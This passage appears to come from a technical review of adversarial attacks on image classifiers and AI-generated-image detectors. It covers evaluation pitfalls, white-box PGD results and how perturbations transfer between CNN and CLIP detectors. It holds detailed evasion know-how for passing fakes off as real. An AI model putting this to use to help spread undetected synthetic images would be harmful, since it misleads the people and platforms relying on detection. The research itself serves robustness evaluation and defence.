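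The largest L2 gap between versions of Auto-PGD appeared on ImageNet, where AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and the original code 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib the difference-of-logits ratio, but they did not test whether this caused the gap. On CIFAR-10, the original averaged 92.9% and AdvLib 90.8%, so the loss may not fully explain the gap.

Scores are less trustworthy for implementations that fail on most images. Under L2, the Torchattacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the undefended network, so it never computed a gradient. Its 5.2% success rate presumably came from images that the network already misclassified. By the score's definition, it should have received about 0%, but the published table gives 66.2%.

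### Checks that expose a weak attack

An evaluator relying on that Torchattacks run would have reported 94.8% robust accuracy for an undefended network. The same implementation was among the best in a separate L-infinity test that processed one image at a time, so the failure probably came from processing images in batches. Counting the gradient computations would have revealed the failure.

Weak attacks can also rank networks in the wrong order. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, the published robust accuracy was 66.9% for Wang and Zhang's network and 47.0% for one by Mądry and colleagues. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 26.9% for Wang and Zhang's network and 44.0% for the other. PGD with cross-entropy and a step of ε/10 had given Wang and Zhang's network a robust accuracy of 69.6%, which seemed to confirm the published figure.

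If a plot of the attacker's objective is still rising at the last iteration, the attack needs more steps. A flat curve may still be below the highest value an attack could reach. Croce and Hein ran L-infinity PGD for 1,000 iterations on four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The curves levelled off below the values that Auto-PGD reached on the same networks. Adding steps at the same step size can therefore give false reassurance, so an evaluator should vary the step size too.

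**Restarts.** If one run has a 20% chance of finding an existing adversarial example for an image, five independent runs all miss it 33% of the time, and 20 runs about 1% of the time. Restarts don't help if every run fails for the same reason, such as a vanishing gradient. For a fixed amount of computing time, more restarts also mean fewer steps per run, as the ART example shows.

Robust accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because a larger L2 ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. With an L2 budget of √d/2 on the 0-to-1 scale, where d is the number of pixel values, the attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey. This budget is 27.7 for CIFAR-10 and 194 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The model assigns all these grey images to the same class, so on a test set with equally many images per class, its true robust accuracy is at most 10% with ten classes and 50%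 with two. If a real-versus-synthetic detector appears to have 80% robust accuracy at that budget, the attack is broken.

Gradient-free attacks are usually weaker than gradient-based ones because they have less information. On the five L2 networks for CIFAR-10, Square Attack left between 77% and 83% accuracy, well above what Auto-PGD left. If a gradient-free attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. This happened with a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues, which had 79.3% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. FAB fooled it on no additional images, and the better version of Auto-PGD left 32.3% accuracy, but Square Attack left only 20.4%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

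The second attack must also target the whole system. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a separate detector that rejects attacked images, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and got past the detector. To check for misleading gradients, they ran SimBA, a gradient-free attack, with 1,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It lowered the unprotected classifier to 5.5% robust accuracy but left the protected system at 97.6%, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images. However, SimBA used only the classifier's output and did not try to evade the detector. At the same budget and detector setting, a gradient-based attack designed to evade both lowered the protected system to 33.7%, and PGD on a combined objective lowered it to between 20.7% and 23.4%.

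## Experiments with full access to the detector

In 2024, De Rosa and colleagues ran L2-PGD on eight synthetic-image detectors and fooled all of them on every test image, but they allowed large changes to the images. In 2020, Carlini and Farid had defeated one detector with L2 changes that were apparently dozens of times smaller. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover newer detectors, but they limit the largest change to any pixel value (the L-infinity norm) instead of the L2 norm.

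### l2-PGD against eight detectors

De Rosa and colleagues trained all eight detectors on the same photographs from the public collections COCO and LSUN and the same images from latent diffusion models. The training images therefore cannot explain differences in robustness between the detectors.

| Family | Network | Retrained part | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | ResNet-50 | Whole network | Light |
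| CNN | ResNet-50 without early downsampling | Whole network | Light |
| CNN | ResNet-50 without early downsampling | Whole network | Strong |
| CNN | ConvNeXt Tiny without early downsampling | Whole network | Strong |
| CLIP | ViT-L | Last layer | Light |
| CLIP | ViT-g | Last layer | Light |
| CLIP | ViT-B | Whole network | Light |
| CLIP | ViT-B | Whole network | Strong |

Light augmentation means that they compressed and blurred training images. Strong augmentation adds rescaling, cut-out patches, noise and colour changes.

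The experiments used 1,000 COCO photographs and 1,000 latent-diffusion images, all cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. l2-PGD had a 100% success rate on every detector at ε = 8 and ε = 16, which are probably L2 norms on the 0-to-1 scale. DI²-FGSM and the Robust White-Box Attack also reached 100% throughout. If an attack succeeded on all 2,000 images, it would very likely fail on fewer than 0.15% of similar images.

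The paper doesn't give the number of steps and describes the step size only as much smaller than 1. This gap would be serious if the attack had failed, but it matters less because the attack succeeded. The result is unlikely to be due to random corruption. A norm of 8 amounts to about 5.3 grey levels per value, which is enough noise to disturb some detectors. But noise tends to push all images towards the same label, so it could hardly make the detector misclassify every photograph and every fake.

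The 100% success rate at ε = 8 doesn't show which detectors are more robust. A detector that can be fooled by a perturbation of norm 0.1 and one that requires a norm of 7 would get the same result. De Rosa and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 64, but they plot those results only for perturbations transferred from one detector to another. They conclude that CLIP-based detectors are no more robust than CNN-based ones. Their data support this for ε = 8 and above, but below 8, fooling one family might still require much larger perturbations than fooling the other.

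De Rosa and colleagues' universal attack is somewhat more informative because its success rate did not reach the ceiling. It accumulates gradients over a large sample of images to produce one noise pattern that can be added to any picture. It succeeded more than 70% of the time on all eight detectors at both strengths. On an exactly linear detector, a fixed pattern would shift every score by the same amount. It could make fakes pass as photographs or photographs pass as fakes, but not both, so its success rate on a balanced, correctly classified test set could not exceed 50%. De Rosa and colleagues don't say whether they used a single pattern for both kinds of image or computed one for each. If they used a single pattern, the detectors must respond to it differently depending on the image. If they computed two, the result only requires many images of the same kind to share a vulnerable direction.

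### Much smaller changes

Carlini and Farid attacked Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 detector in 2020 with a random sample of 10,000 synthetic images at 224 × 224 pixels. Their L2 attack was not l2-PGD. It had no fixed budget and instead searched for the smallest change that would make each image pass as real, by minimising

‖δ‖₂ + c·f(x + δ).

They had to search for a suitable c, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each value, they ran 1,000 iterations of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

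They set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of real images. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale reduced the true positive rate to 50%, and a norm of 0.1 reduced it to 0.1%. Random guessing with the same false positive rate would flag 5% of fakes, so the detector was still far better than chance at 0.02 and far worse at 0.1, although they call the 50% rate "chance performance".

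If a change with an l2 norm of 0.1 or less is enough to defeat the detector on 99.9% of the fakes, a perfect l2-PGD search within a ball of radius 0.1 would succeed on at least that share. This holds only for images with fractional pixel values, because rounding to whole grey levels destroys such small perturbations. If De Rosa and colleagues measured ε on the same scale, their smaller budget, ε = 8, was 80 times the norm that had defeated this earlier detector almost completely. One of their eight detectors has the same architecture, so its complete failure at that budget is unsurprising.

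Carlini and Farid also ran another attack that, like l2-PGD, lowers the detector's score as far as possible within a fixed limit. The limit they report is the share of pixels changed, with each value moving by at most 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. On images saved as PNG files, changing 40% of the pixels reduced the AUROC from 0.966 to 0.27, and changing all of them reduced it to 0.0005. The L2 norms of these changes are at most about 0.96 and 1.52, respectively.

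The results of the two attacks are not directly comparable. A minimum-norm attack stops once a fake falls just below the threshold, where it may still score higher than 95% of real images. The true positive rate could then be zero while the AUROC remained near 0.95. A fixed-budget attack doesn't stop there, so it can push the AUROC towards zero.

Frank and colleagues' detector failed similarly. Because this detector also names the generator that produced an image, Carlini and Farid counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the image as real, not if it named the wrong generator. Changing half of the pixels by one grey level, a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 1.08, reduced the true positive rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

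Two further attacks from 2020 did not need a new perturbation for every image. One used a visible 24 × 24 pixel noise patch, computed from 5,000 images and tested on 10,000 others. It reduced the AUROC of Wang and colleagues' detector from 0.966 to 0.085, but a patch of that size can have an L2 norm of up to about 42. The other changed the setting that controls small details, such as freckles, in the generator StyleGAN. One fixed setting reduced the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.17 on newly generated faces. This attack has no pixel budget because it generates a slightly different picture instead of altering an existing one.

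### Comparison with an ImageNet classifier

Carlini and Farid compared the detector with an ImageNet classifier that had the same architecture and took images of the same size. Their results section says the classifier needed a distortion "over 16 times larger" to fall to chance performance, which would be a norm above 0.32. Their discussion says forensic detectors need perturbations "roughly 10 times smaller" than ImageNet classifiers do. They don't explain why the two figures differ. The ratio also depends on what counts as chance performance, which is different for two classes than for a thousand. It is safer to say that the detector was about an order of magnitude more sensitive than to rely on either figure.

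One would expect such a gap if detectors rely on faint traces while object classifiers use larger features. Another possible explanation for this detector is a JPEG artefact in its training data. Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations from 2,000 StyleGAN images and found a regular pattern aligned with JPEG's 8 × 8 compression blocks. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that such an artefact caused it. If so, part of the detector's sensitivity was unrelated to image generation, and a detector trained on cleaner data might need larger perturbations. The ratio of 10 or 16 should therefore not be applied to current detectors.

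### Trained detectors in 2025 and 2026

Every L-infinity budget fits inside a larger L2 budget, so a successful L-infinity attack proves that a successful perturbation exists within that L2 budget. It doesn't show whether a much smaller L2 budget would be enough.

For the RAID benchmark in 2025, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors with 10 steps of PGD, starting from the unmodified image. They first retrained four of the detectors because the published versions did poorly on the benchmark's clean images. Wang and colleagues' original detector, for example, had an AUROC of 0.46. The white-box test used 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of four generators. The table gives the AUROC at two L-infinity budgets, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale.

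| Detector | Clean images | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (CNN), retrained | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Corvi and colleagues (CNN), retrained | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cavia and colleagues (CNN, 9 × 9 patches), retrained | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chen and colleagues (CNN, ConvNeXt) | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Ojha and colleagues (CLIP), retrained | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chen and colleagues (CLIP) | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
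| Koutlis and Papadopoulos (CLIP) | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Eddoubi and colleagues perturbed real and synthetic images, so an AUROC of 0.00 means that almost every real image scored higher than almost every synthetic one. They report an "attack success rate", but define it as the relative drop in AUROC, not as the share of flipped labels. Under this definition, an attack that reduces a perfect detector to guessing has a success rate of 50%.

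Even these attacks fall short of the worst case, as the result for Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector shows. Its AUROC rose from 0.05 to 0.07 when the budget doubled, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. At 32/255, perturbations computed on Chen and colleagues' CLIP-based detector lowered the AUROC of Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector to 0.01, so they were more effective than those computed from its own gradients. Ten steps were apparently too few or too coarse here. Eddoubi and colleagues chose a short run because longer optimisation tends to make perturbations transfer less well to other detectors, and transfer was the main purpose of their dataset.

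RAID's budgets are also large. At 256 × 256 pixels, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 27.8. This is equivalent to 16 grey levels per value, compared with 5.3 grey levels for De Rosa and colleagues' ε = 8. Eddoubi and colleagues explicitly avoid calling RAID's perturbations imperceptible. At 16/255, its images had an average structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals of 0.63, where 1 means identical.

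*Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (Diao, Zhai and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. The researchers attacked two CNN-based detectors, with separate versions of each trained on ProGAN and Stable Diffusion images. Every attack had 10 steps of 2/255 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, and was run only on images that the detector had classified correctly.

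| Attack | ResNet-50, ProGAN | MobileNet, ProGAN | ResNet-50, Stable Diffusion | MobileNet, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign steps (I-FGSM) | 52.1% | 75.4% | 78.3% | 58.9% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 52.1% | 75.4% | 78.3% | 59.0% |
| PGD | 78.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| FPBA | 98.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

FPBA, the paper's own method, averages gradients in each step over copies of the image with randomly altered frequencies and over three small classifiers added to the detector. For the ResNet-50 trained on ProGAN images, an evaluator who ran only PGD would have reported a robust accuracy of 21.7% on these images, and one who ran only I-FGSM would have reported 47.9%. The true figure is at most 1.1%.

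I-FGSM may be weak here because the gradient vanishes. Adding momentum changed its success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, although momentum normally changes an attack's path. A gradient of exactly zero on the images where the attack failed would explain this, because I-FGSM could not change those images with or without momentum. Diao and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, whose computed gradient can round to zero when a detector is very confident. PGD usually starts from a random point, where the gradient may no longer be zero, and FPBA's altered copies could help in the same way. Differentiating the raw score instead would be a simple way to check this.

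### Reconstruction-based detectors

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked AEROBLADE, DIRE and LaRE². LaRE² adds noise to an image's compressed code and measures how well a diffusion model predicts that noise. They set up each detector separately for four generators (ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM), giving 12 combinations. Each generator had its own test set of 5,000 photographs and 5,000 synthetic images.

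DIRE is the hardest of the three to attack because it runs the image through many diffusion steps to noise and back. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate state, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Jiang and colleagues instead treat the process as a differential equation and solve a second equation backwards to get the gradient, which takes the same amount of memory however many steps the detector uses.

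With 100 steps of Auto-PGD and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, robust accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all 12 combinations. A detector that labels every image real would still score 50% on a balanced test set, so the attack must have caused real images to be classified as synthetic and synthetic images as real. Random Gaussian noise limited to the same budget reduced accuracy much less in some cases. With this noise, DIRE kept about 85% accuracy on FLUX images and LaRE² about 75%.

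Differences between the detectors that were not visible at 8/255 appeared at smaller budgets. At 1/255, AEROBLADE kept about 20% accuracy even after 100 steps. LaRE² resisted for a while on ADM and FLUX images at low budgets before its accuracy also fell to nearly zero, and DIRE's accuracy collapsed as soon as the attack began.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this fragility to the weakness of the signal. They measured how far the attack changes the features φ(x) that a detector computes from an image, relative to their original size:

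ρ = ‖φ(x_adv) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖φ(x)‖₂.

For DIRE, φ(x) is the difference between the image and its reconstruction. The average ρ was about 0.9, meaning that the attack changed this difference by almost as much as the difference's original length. Random noise within the same budget usually changed the features less. These results agree with the theoretical prediction for detectors that rely on weak traces, although DIRE uses a reconstruction error instead of a trace in the pixels.

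Demchenko and colleagues studied three training-free detectors in 2026: AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. They used 300 synthetic images from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, together with 100 photographs, all at 512 × 512 pixels. They tried maximising two different quantities:

- Latent attack: ‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖₂, the distance between the compressed codes of the original and the perturbed image, where E is the encoder.
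- Pixel attack: LPIPS(x + δ, AE(x + δ)), the visual difference between the perturbed image and its reconstruction.

The latent attack uses the L2 norm to measure the distance between codes, not the size of the perturbation, so it is not l2-PGD. Both attacks took 20 sign steps under an L-infinity limit. The latent attack needs its random start because, at the unmodified image, the distance between the codes is zero and provides no direction to follow.

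Only the synthetic images were perturbed, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate attacked fakes as more likely to be real than actual photographs. The AUROC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or lower at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. A budget of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 13.9 at this image size. RDD was slightly more robust than the other two. The pixel attack was more effective than the latent attack but also more noticeable. At 3/255, its LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack.

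AEROBLADE seems to do better here than in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where it already failed on about 80% of images at 1/255. Differences between the attacks could explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues attacked photographs as well as fakes and used five times as many steps. Demchenko and colleagues changed only the fakes' scores, so those scores had to shift further to overlap with the photographs' scores.

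The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how a detector measures reconstruction error. When Demchenko and colleagues replaced LPIPS in the pixel attack with mean squared error, the attack became considerably weaker. It still worked, except against HFI and RDD when they used only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.

RDD has a second score, based on a diffusion model instead of an autoencoder, that may make it harder to attack. The main experiments leave this score out. In a test on 100 Midjourney images, it separated fakes from photographs better as the perturbation grew, because the diffusion model had more trouble reconstructing the perturbed images. Adding it made the detector much more resistant to the latent attack but helped little against the pixel attack. But neither attack targeted this score, so an attack on both scores might remove the benefit.

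### Fake-to-real and real-to-fake

In their 2020 experiments, Carlini and Farid found it easier to pass a fake off as real than to make a photograph look fake. When each value could change by at most 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, changing 1% of the pixels was enough to fool the detector on half of the fakes, while half of the photographs required just under 7%. Changing 2% of the pixels fooled the detector on 71.3% of the fakes, 4% on 89.7%, and less than 11% on nearly all.

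The gap is smaller in L2 terms. If every value in the affected pixels changes by one level, the L2 norm is 0.15 when 1% of the pixels are affected and 0.40 when 7% are, a ratio of about 2.6. The gap also depends on the detector's threshold. Raising the threshold moves it closer to the scores of detected fakes and further from those of photographs. Reducing the allowed false positive rate from 5% to 1% would therefore make photographs harder to attack and fakes easier.

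More recent white-box results show little difference between attacks on photographs and attacks on fakes, but at budgets where detectors misclassify almost every image. Diao and colleagues used FPBA on a transformer-based detector trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. In tests with the same generator, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of photographs and 98.3% of fakes. Smaller budgets could still reveal an asymmetry like the one from 2020.

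The asymmetry for AEROBLADE arises because a fake-to-real attack increases the reconstruction error, which has no fixed upper limit, while a real-to-fake attack has to reduce an error that is already small and cannot fall below zero. Jiang and colleagues found that the relative change in this error was much larger for fakes. Both attacks still worked at 8/255, because a photograph's error only has to fall below the threshold.

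### From worst case to actual evasion

A white-box success rate is the share of images on which the attack works when the attacker has the detector's weights or an equivalent and the perturbed file reaches the detector unchanged. It does not measure how many people try to evade detectors or how often they meet these conditions.

Many synthetic images can evade detection without an attack. Diao and colleagues' transformer-based detector caught only 21% of unperturbed Midjourney images, 1.5% of those from ADM and 0.1% of those from BigGAN. The researchers attacked only correctly classified images, which makes sense for measuring fragility but leaves these misses out of their attack success rates.

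Carlini and Farid point out that real attackers can make visible changes too. Ordinary resizing, cropping or recompression often lowered the true positive rate by more than ten percentage points. Someone who needs a believable profile picture can also upload one generated face after another until the detector misses one. If the detector catches 90% of fakes and its errors are independent, this takes ten attempts on average.

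A platform may process a file before checking it. Eddoubi and colleagues saved their images as PNG files and deliberately tested them without further processing. Demchenko and colleagues tested compression and blur, and found that mild processing, such as JPEG compression at quality 90, slightly improved the detection of attacked images. Stronger processing made detection worse again because it also removed the differences that the detectors rely on.

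## Experiments without access to the detector

A perturbation computed on one synthetic-image detector usually fools another only if the two are built similarly. In 2024, De Rosa and colleagues found that L2-PGD perturbations transferred poorly between CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly found the same pattern under L-infinity limits. They also found that perturbations computed on several detectors at once fool a much wider range of detectors.

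### l2-PGD from one detector to another

De Rosa and colleagues computed perturbations on each of their eight detectors and tested them on the other seven. They used the same 1,000 photographs and 1,000 fakes as in their white-box tests and measured the share of images that the target detector misclassified. When perturbations computed on a CNN-based detector were tested on a CLIP-based one, or the reverse, this share stayed below 46% at ε = 8 and below 64% at ε = 16 (probably L2 norms on the 0-to-1 scale).

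Perturbations did not always transfer between detectors of the same family. They transferred well among the three CNN-based detectors that do not downsample in their first layer, a ConvNeXt and two ResNet-50s. They did not transfer from these three to the fourth CNN-based detector, a ResNet-50 that does downsample early. Early downsampling therefore seems to matter more for transfer than whether the detector is a ConvNeXt or a ResNet-50. Images from ProGAN gave similar results.

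On a balanced test set, any damage that pushes all images towards one label can produce a success rate of up to 50%, so such damage could explain the 46% rate. De Rosa and colleagues do not report a test with random noise of the same norm. A rate of 64% requires errors in both directions, because even if the target misclassified every fake, it would also have to misclassify 28% of the photographs.

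De Rosa and colleagues also measured fake-to-real and real-to-fake attacks separately, at strengths from ε = 1 to ε = 64. When source and target belonged to the same family, success rose smoothly with strength. Across families, CNN-based targets were vulnerable to fake-to-real attacks, which matter most to someone spreading fakes. CLIP-based targets held up better against those attacks. They were weaker against real-to-fake attacks, but only at strengths where the distortion was no longer negligible. One possible explanation is that strong noise covers the fine traces a CNN-based detector relies on, so fakes pass as real, while a CLIP-based detector treats the noise as a sign of generation.

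### Where the noise sits in the frequency spectrum

De Rosa and colleagues examined the frequencies in the perturbations to find out why they transfer only within a detector family. A Fourier transform splits a noise pattern into waves. Low frequencies are gradual variations across the image, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. For each attack and detector, the researchers took 1,000 perturbations of photographs and 1,000 of fakes, computed the squared magnitude of every wave, and averaged the results into a power spectrum.

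Noise made against CNN-based detectors was strongest at medium and high frequencies and about equally strong in all directions. De Rosa and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that convolutional networks capture fine detail better than transformers, which are better at relating distant parts of an image. The exception was the detector with early downsampling, for which the noise was at lower frequencies. Its first layer discards much of an image's high-frequency content, so an attacker gains little by changing that content. This also explains why noise made against the other three CNN-based detectors did not work on it.

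Noise made against CLIP-based detectors was concentrated at medium and low frequencies, and its spectrum was cross-shaped. This pattern comes from the square patches, here 14 or 16 pixels wide, that a vision transformer processes as blocks. The spectrum of a uniform square block is the product of a horizontal and a vertical factor, each largest near zero frequency, so the product is largest along the two axes and forms a cross. Each factor is zero for waves that complete a whole number of cycles within the block, because their peaks and troughs cancel. De Rosa and colleagues found these regular zeros along the arms of the cross.

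Detectors trained with strong augmentation responded to a wider range of frequencies than otherwise identical detectors trained with light augmentation.

The link between spectra and transfer follows from the linear approximation. Let g_s be the surrogate's gradient, g_t the target's, and θ the angle between them. A perturbation of L2 norm ε along g_s changes the target's score by about

ε‖g_t‖₂ cos θ,

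which is as much as a white-box perturbation of norm ε·cos θ would achieve. With cos θ = 0.05, for example, a transferred perturbation of norm 8 works like a white-box one of norm 0.4. The cosine can also be computed frequency by frequency, by multiplying the matching waves of the two gradients and adding up the products. If the gradients have their energy at different frequencies, all the products are small and little transfers.

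Two gradients with identical power spectra can still be at right angles, because a power spectrum gives the strength of each wave but not the position of its peaks. The spectra can therefore explain why attacks fail to transfer between families, but not why they transfer within one.

Attacks also show only where an attacker can change the detector's score, which may not be where the detector finds its evidence. De Rosa and colleagues avoided this problem by testing detectors on low-pass filtered images instead of attacking them, and there too the CNN-based detector needed finer detail than the CLIP-based one. Both detectors were trained with strong augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain the difference. The test covers only one detector from each family, but it agrees with the same group's earlier observation that passing a fake image through an autoencoder, which mainly alters high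 frequencies, is very effective against CNN-based detectors and hardly affects CLIP-based ones.

### Transfer under L-infinity limits

Carlini and Farid's 2020 transfer attack was far more successful. They trained a ResNet-18 as a surrogate and changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, which limits the perturbation's L2 norm to just 1.52 at their image size. The perturbations lowered the surrogate's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.003 and that of Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 0.96 to 0.22.

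Carlini and Farid call this attack their weakest but also their most realistic. Their surrogate was smaller and less accurate than the target, and it was not pretrained on ImageNet. However, both models were residual networks that downsample early and were trained on ProGAN images. The experiment shows that a crude copy of a detector can be enough to fool it, but it does not test whether the attack transfers to a different kind of detector.

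Eddoubi and colleagues tested transfer between families for RAID in 2025. They measured success by the relative fall in AUROC, so 100% means the target ranks every fake below every photograph. The table gives this fall in percent for an L-infinity budget of 16/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Each row is a surrogate and each column is a target.

| Surrogate | Wang (CNN) | Corvi (CNN) | Chen (CNN) | Chen (CLIP) | Koutlis (CLIP) | Ojha (CLIP) |
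|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (CNN) | – | 93.3 | 65.9 | 2.2 | 35.2 | 7.3 |
| Corvi (CNN) | 99.3 | – | 90.8 | 7.5 | 41.4 | 9.9 |
| Chen (CNN) | 3.6 | 7.7 | – | 17.0 | 26.9 | 3.4 |
| Chen (CLIP) | 4.3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | – | 95.4 | 91.6 |
| Koutlis (CLIP) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 52.4 | 89.3 | – | 77.6 |
| Ojha (CLIP) | 5.5 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 95.3 | 92.4 | – |
| All detectors except the target | 73.5 | 87.0 | 78.2 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 86.5 |

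Perturbations computed on one CLIP-based detector had a success rate of at least 77.6% against the other CLIP-based detectors, but at most 5.5% against the CNN-based detectors of Wang and colleagues and Corvi and colleagues. The seventh detector, Cavia and colleagues' network for 9 × 9 patches, was a poor surrogate for all the others, with a success rate of at most 18.5%.

Attacks transferred between CLIP-based detectors can work almost as well as attacks with full access. Ojha and colleagues' detector leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads CLIP already has nearly all of the detector. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps an attacker, using detectors built on frozen pretrained networks, with the surrogate and the target trained on the same data. The attack flipped the classification of every image that a CLIP-based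 detector had classified correctly, and of 99% of such images for a detector built on Swin, another vision transformer. For the pretrained network DINOv2, it flipped only 56%, but even white-box PGD flipped at most 62%.

A detector's family does not fully explain how well perturbations transfer. Mavali and colleagues transferred PGD perturbations between four detectors, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Perturbations made on Chen and colleagues' CLIP-based detector lowered the AUROC of their CNN-based detector from 0.856 to 0.164, while those made on Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector lowered it only to 0.585. Chen and colleagues train both of their detectors with the same method, on photographs paired with diffusion-model reconstructions, so the two may share a weakness.

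Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In Mavali and colleagues' experiments, perturbations computed on Corvi and colleagues' detector lowered the AUROC of Chen and colleagues' CNN-based detector from 0.856 to 0.007, while the reverse transfer lowered the AUROC only from 0.854 to 0.764. Eddoubi and colleagues found the same imbalance, with 90.8% one way and 7.7% the other. The angle between two detectors' gradients is the same in both directions, so the linear approximation suggests that the detectors differ in how far their scores must move before the ranking of real and synthetic images reverses.

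That distance also depends on the test images, because a small perturbation is enough to change the result when the detector's score for an image is already uncertain. Corvi and colleagues' detector had a clean AUROC of 1.00 on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used in its training, and kept at least 0.94 under perturbations computed on any of the other three detectors. On a harder collection, its AUROC was only 0.63 before the attack and between 0.26 and 0.50 after it.

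Attacks also transfer well between detectors of manipulated faces. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five of them with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 9/255. The detectors misclassified 99.6% of images when the attack used their own gradients and 89.8% when it used another detector's. None of the five is a vision transformer, and all were trained on the same collection of videos, so this mostly tests transfer between similar detectors. On faces from a different collection, the detectors misclassified 66.7% of images under the transferred attack, including any they would have misclassified without it.

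For reconstruction-based detectors, the autoencoder serves as the surrogate. Demchenko and colleagues attacked the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX one at a time, and tested detectors that used any of the three. The attack remained effective across autoencoders. Detectors that used the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder were usually the most robust, even when the attack targeted that autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues varied the surrogate's training data and detection method, separately and then together, and concluded that detectors remained highly vulnerable in all three cases.

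### Several surrogates and random noise

An attacker who doesn't know the target detector's family can average the gradients of several detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six of their seven detectors together and tested the perturbations on the one left out. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, success rates ranged from 54.7% to 97.6%, and Cavia and colleagues' detector was the most resistant. Perturbations from CLIP-based surrogates had barely affected the detectors of Wang and colleagues and Corvi and colleagues, but the combined attack reduced their AUROCs to 0.26 and 0.13, respectively.

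The main advantage of the combined attack is that the attacker does not have to guess the target's family. The best single surrogate did better against six of the seven targets. Most targets were also closely related to some of the six surrogates, so the test does not show that a perturbation can transfer to a family it was not optimised against.

Mavali and colleagues also left the target detector out of the surrogates they attacked. Their combined attack lowered the average AUROC to 0.14, compared with 0.488 for attacks on single surrogates. The 0.14 is the average of their results for the individual datasets; one of their tables gives 0.001 instead. Corvi and colleagues' detector still had an AUROC of 0.503 under the combined attack.

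Random noise did much less damage than the combined attack. Eddoubi and colleagues drew Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the budget and clipped it to the same L-infinity limit. Averaged over the seven detectors, the noise had a success rate between 9.8% and 15.9%, depending on the budget, while the combined attack's rate ranged from 64.8% at 8/255 to 86.8% at 32/255. The noise had a somewhat smaller L2 norm, because clipping leaves it with an RMS of about 72% of the limit, while sign steps push many values to the limit. That difference is far too small to explain the gap in success rates, so the direction of the perturbation must account for most of the damage.

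The noise baseline also helps in judging RAID's results on detectors that were not used to build the dataset. Eddoubi and colleagues trained four simple detectors on pretrained networks and attacked them with perturbations from all seven surrogates. At 16/255, the attacks succeeded 12.6% to 14.7% of the time on three detectors and 27.7% of the time on the fourth. The three lower rates are within the range that random noise produced on the original seven detectors. Without a noise test on the new detectors, it is unclear how much of this success is adversarial.

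Five detectors that other groups had developed and trained gave a wider range of results. Three lost between 20.0% and 24.9% of their AUROC. The AUROC of the other two fell much further, from 0.93 to 0.34 and from 0.78 to 0.15. Attacks on several detectors therefore work on some independent detectors, but how well they will work on a new one is hard to predict.

### Why the results seem to conflict

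De Rosa and colleagues conclude that attacks do not transfer easily, while two other papers, one by Carlini and Farid and one by Eddoubi and colleagues, emphasize how well attacks transfer. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of surrogate. Carlini and Farid used a surrogate closely related to the target, and Eddoubi and colleagues' strongest claims concern perturbations made using several model families at once. When Eddoubi and colleagues used a single surrogate from a different family than the target, they too usually found weak transfer.

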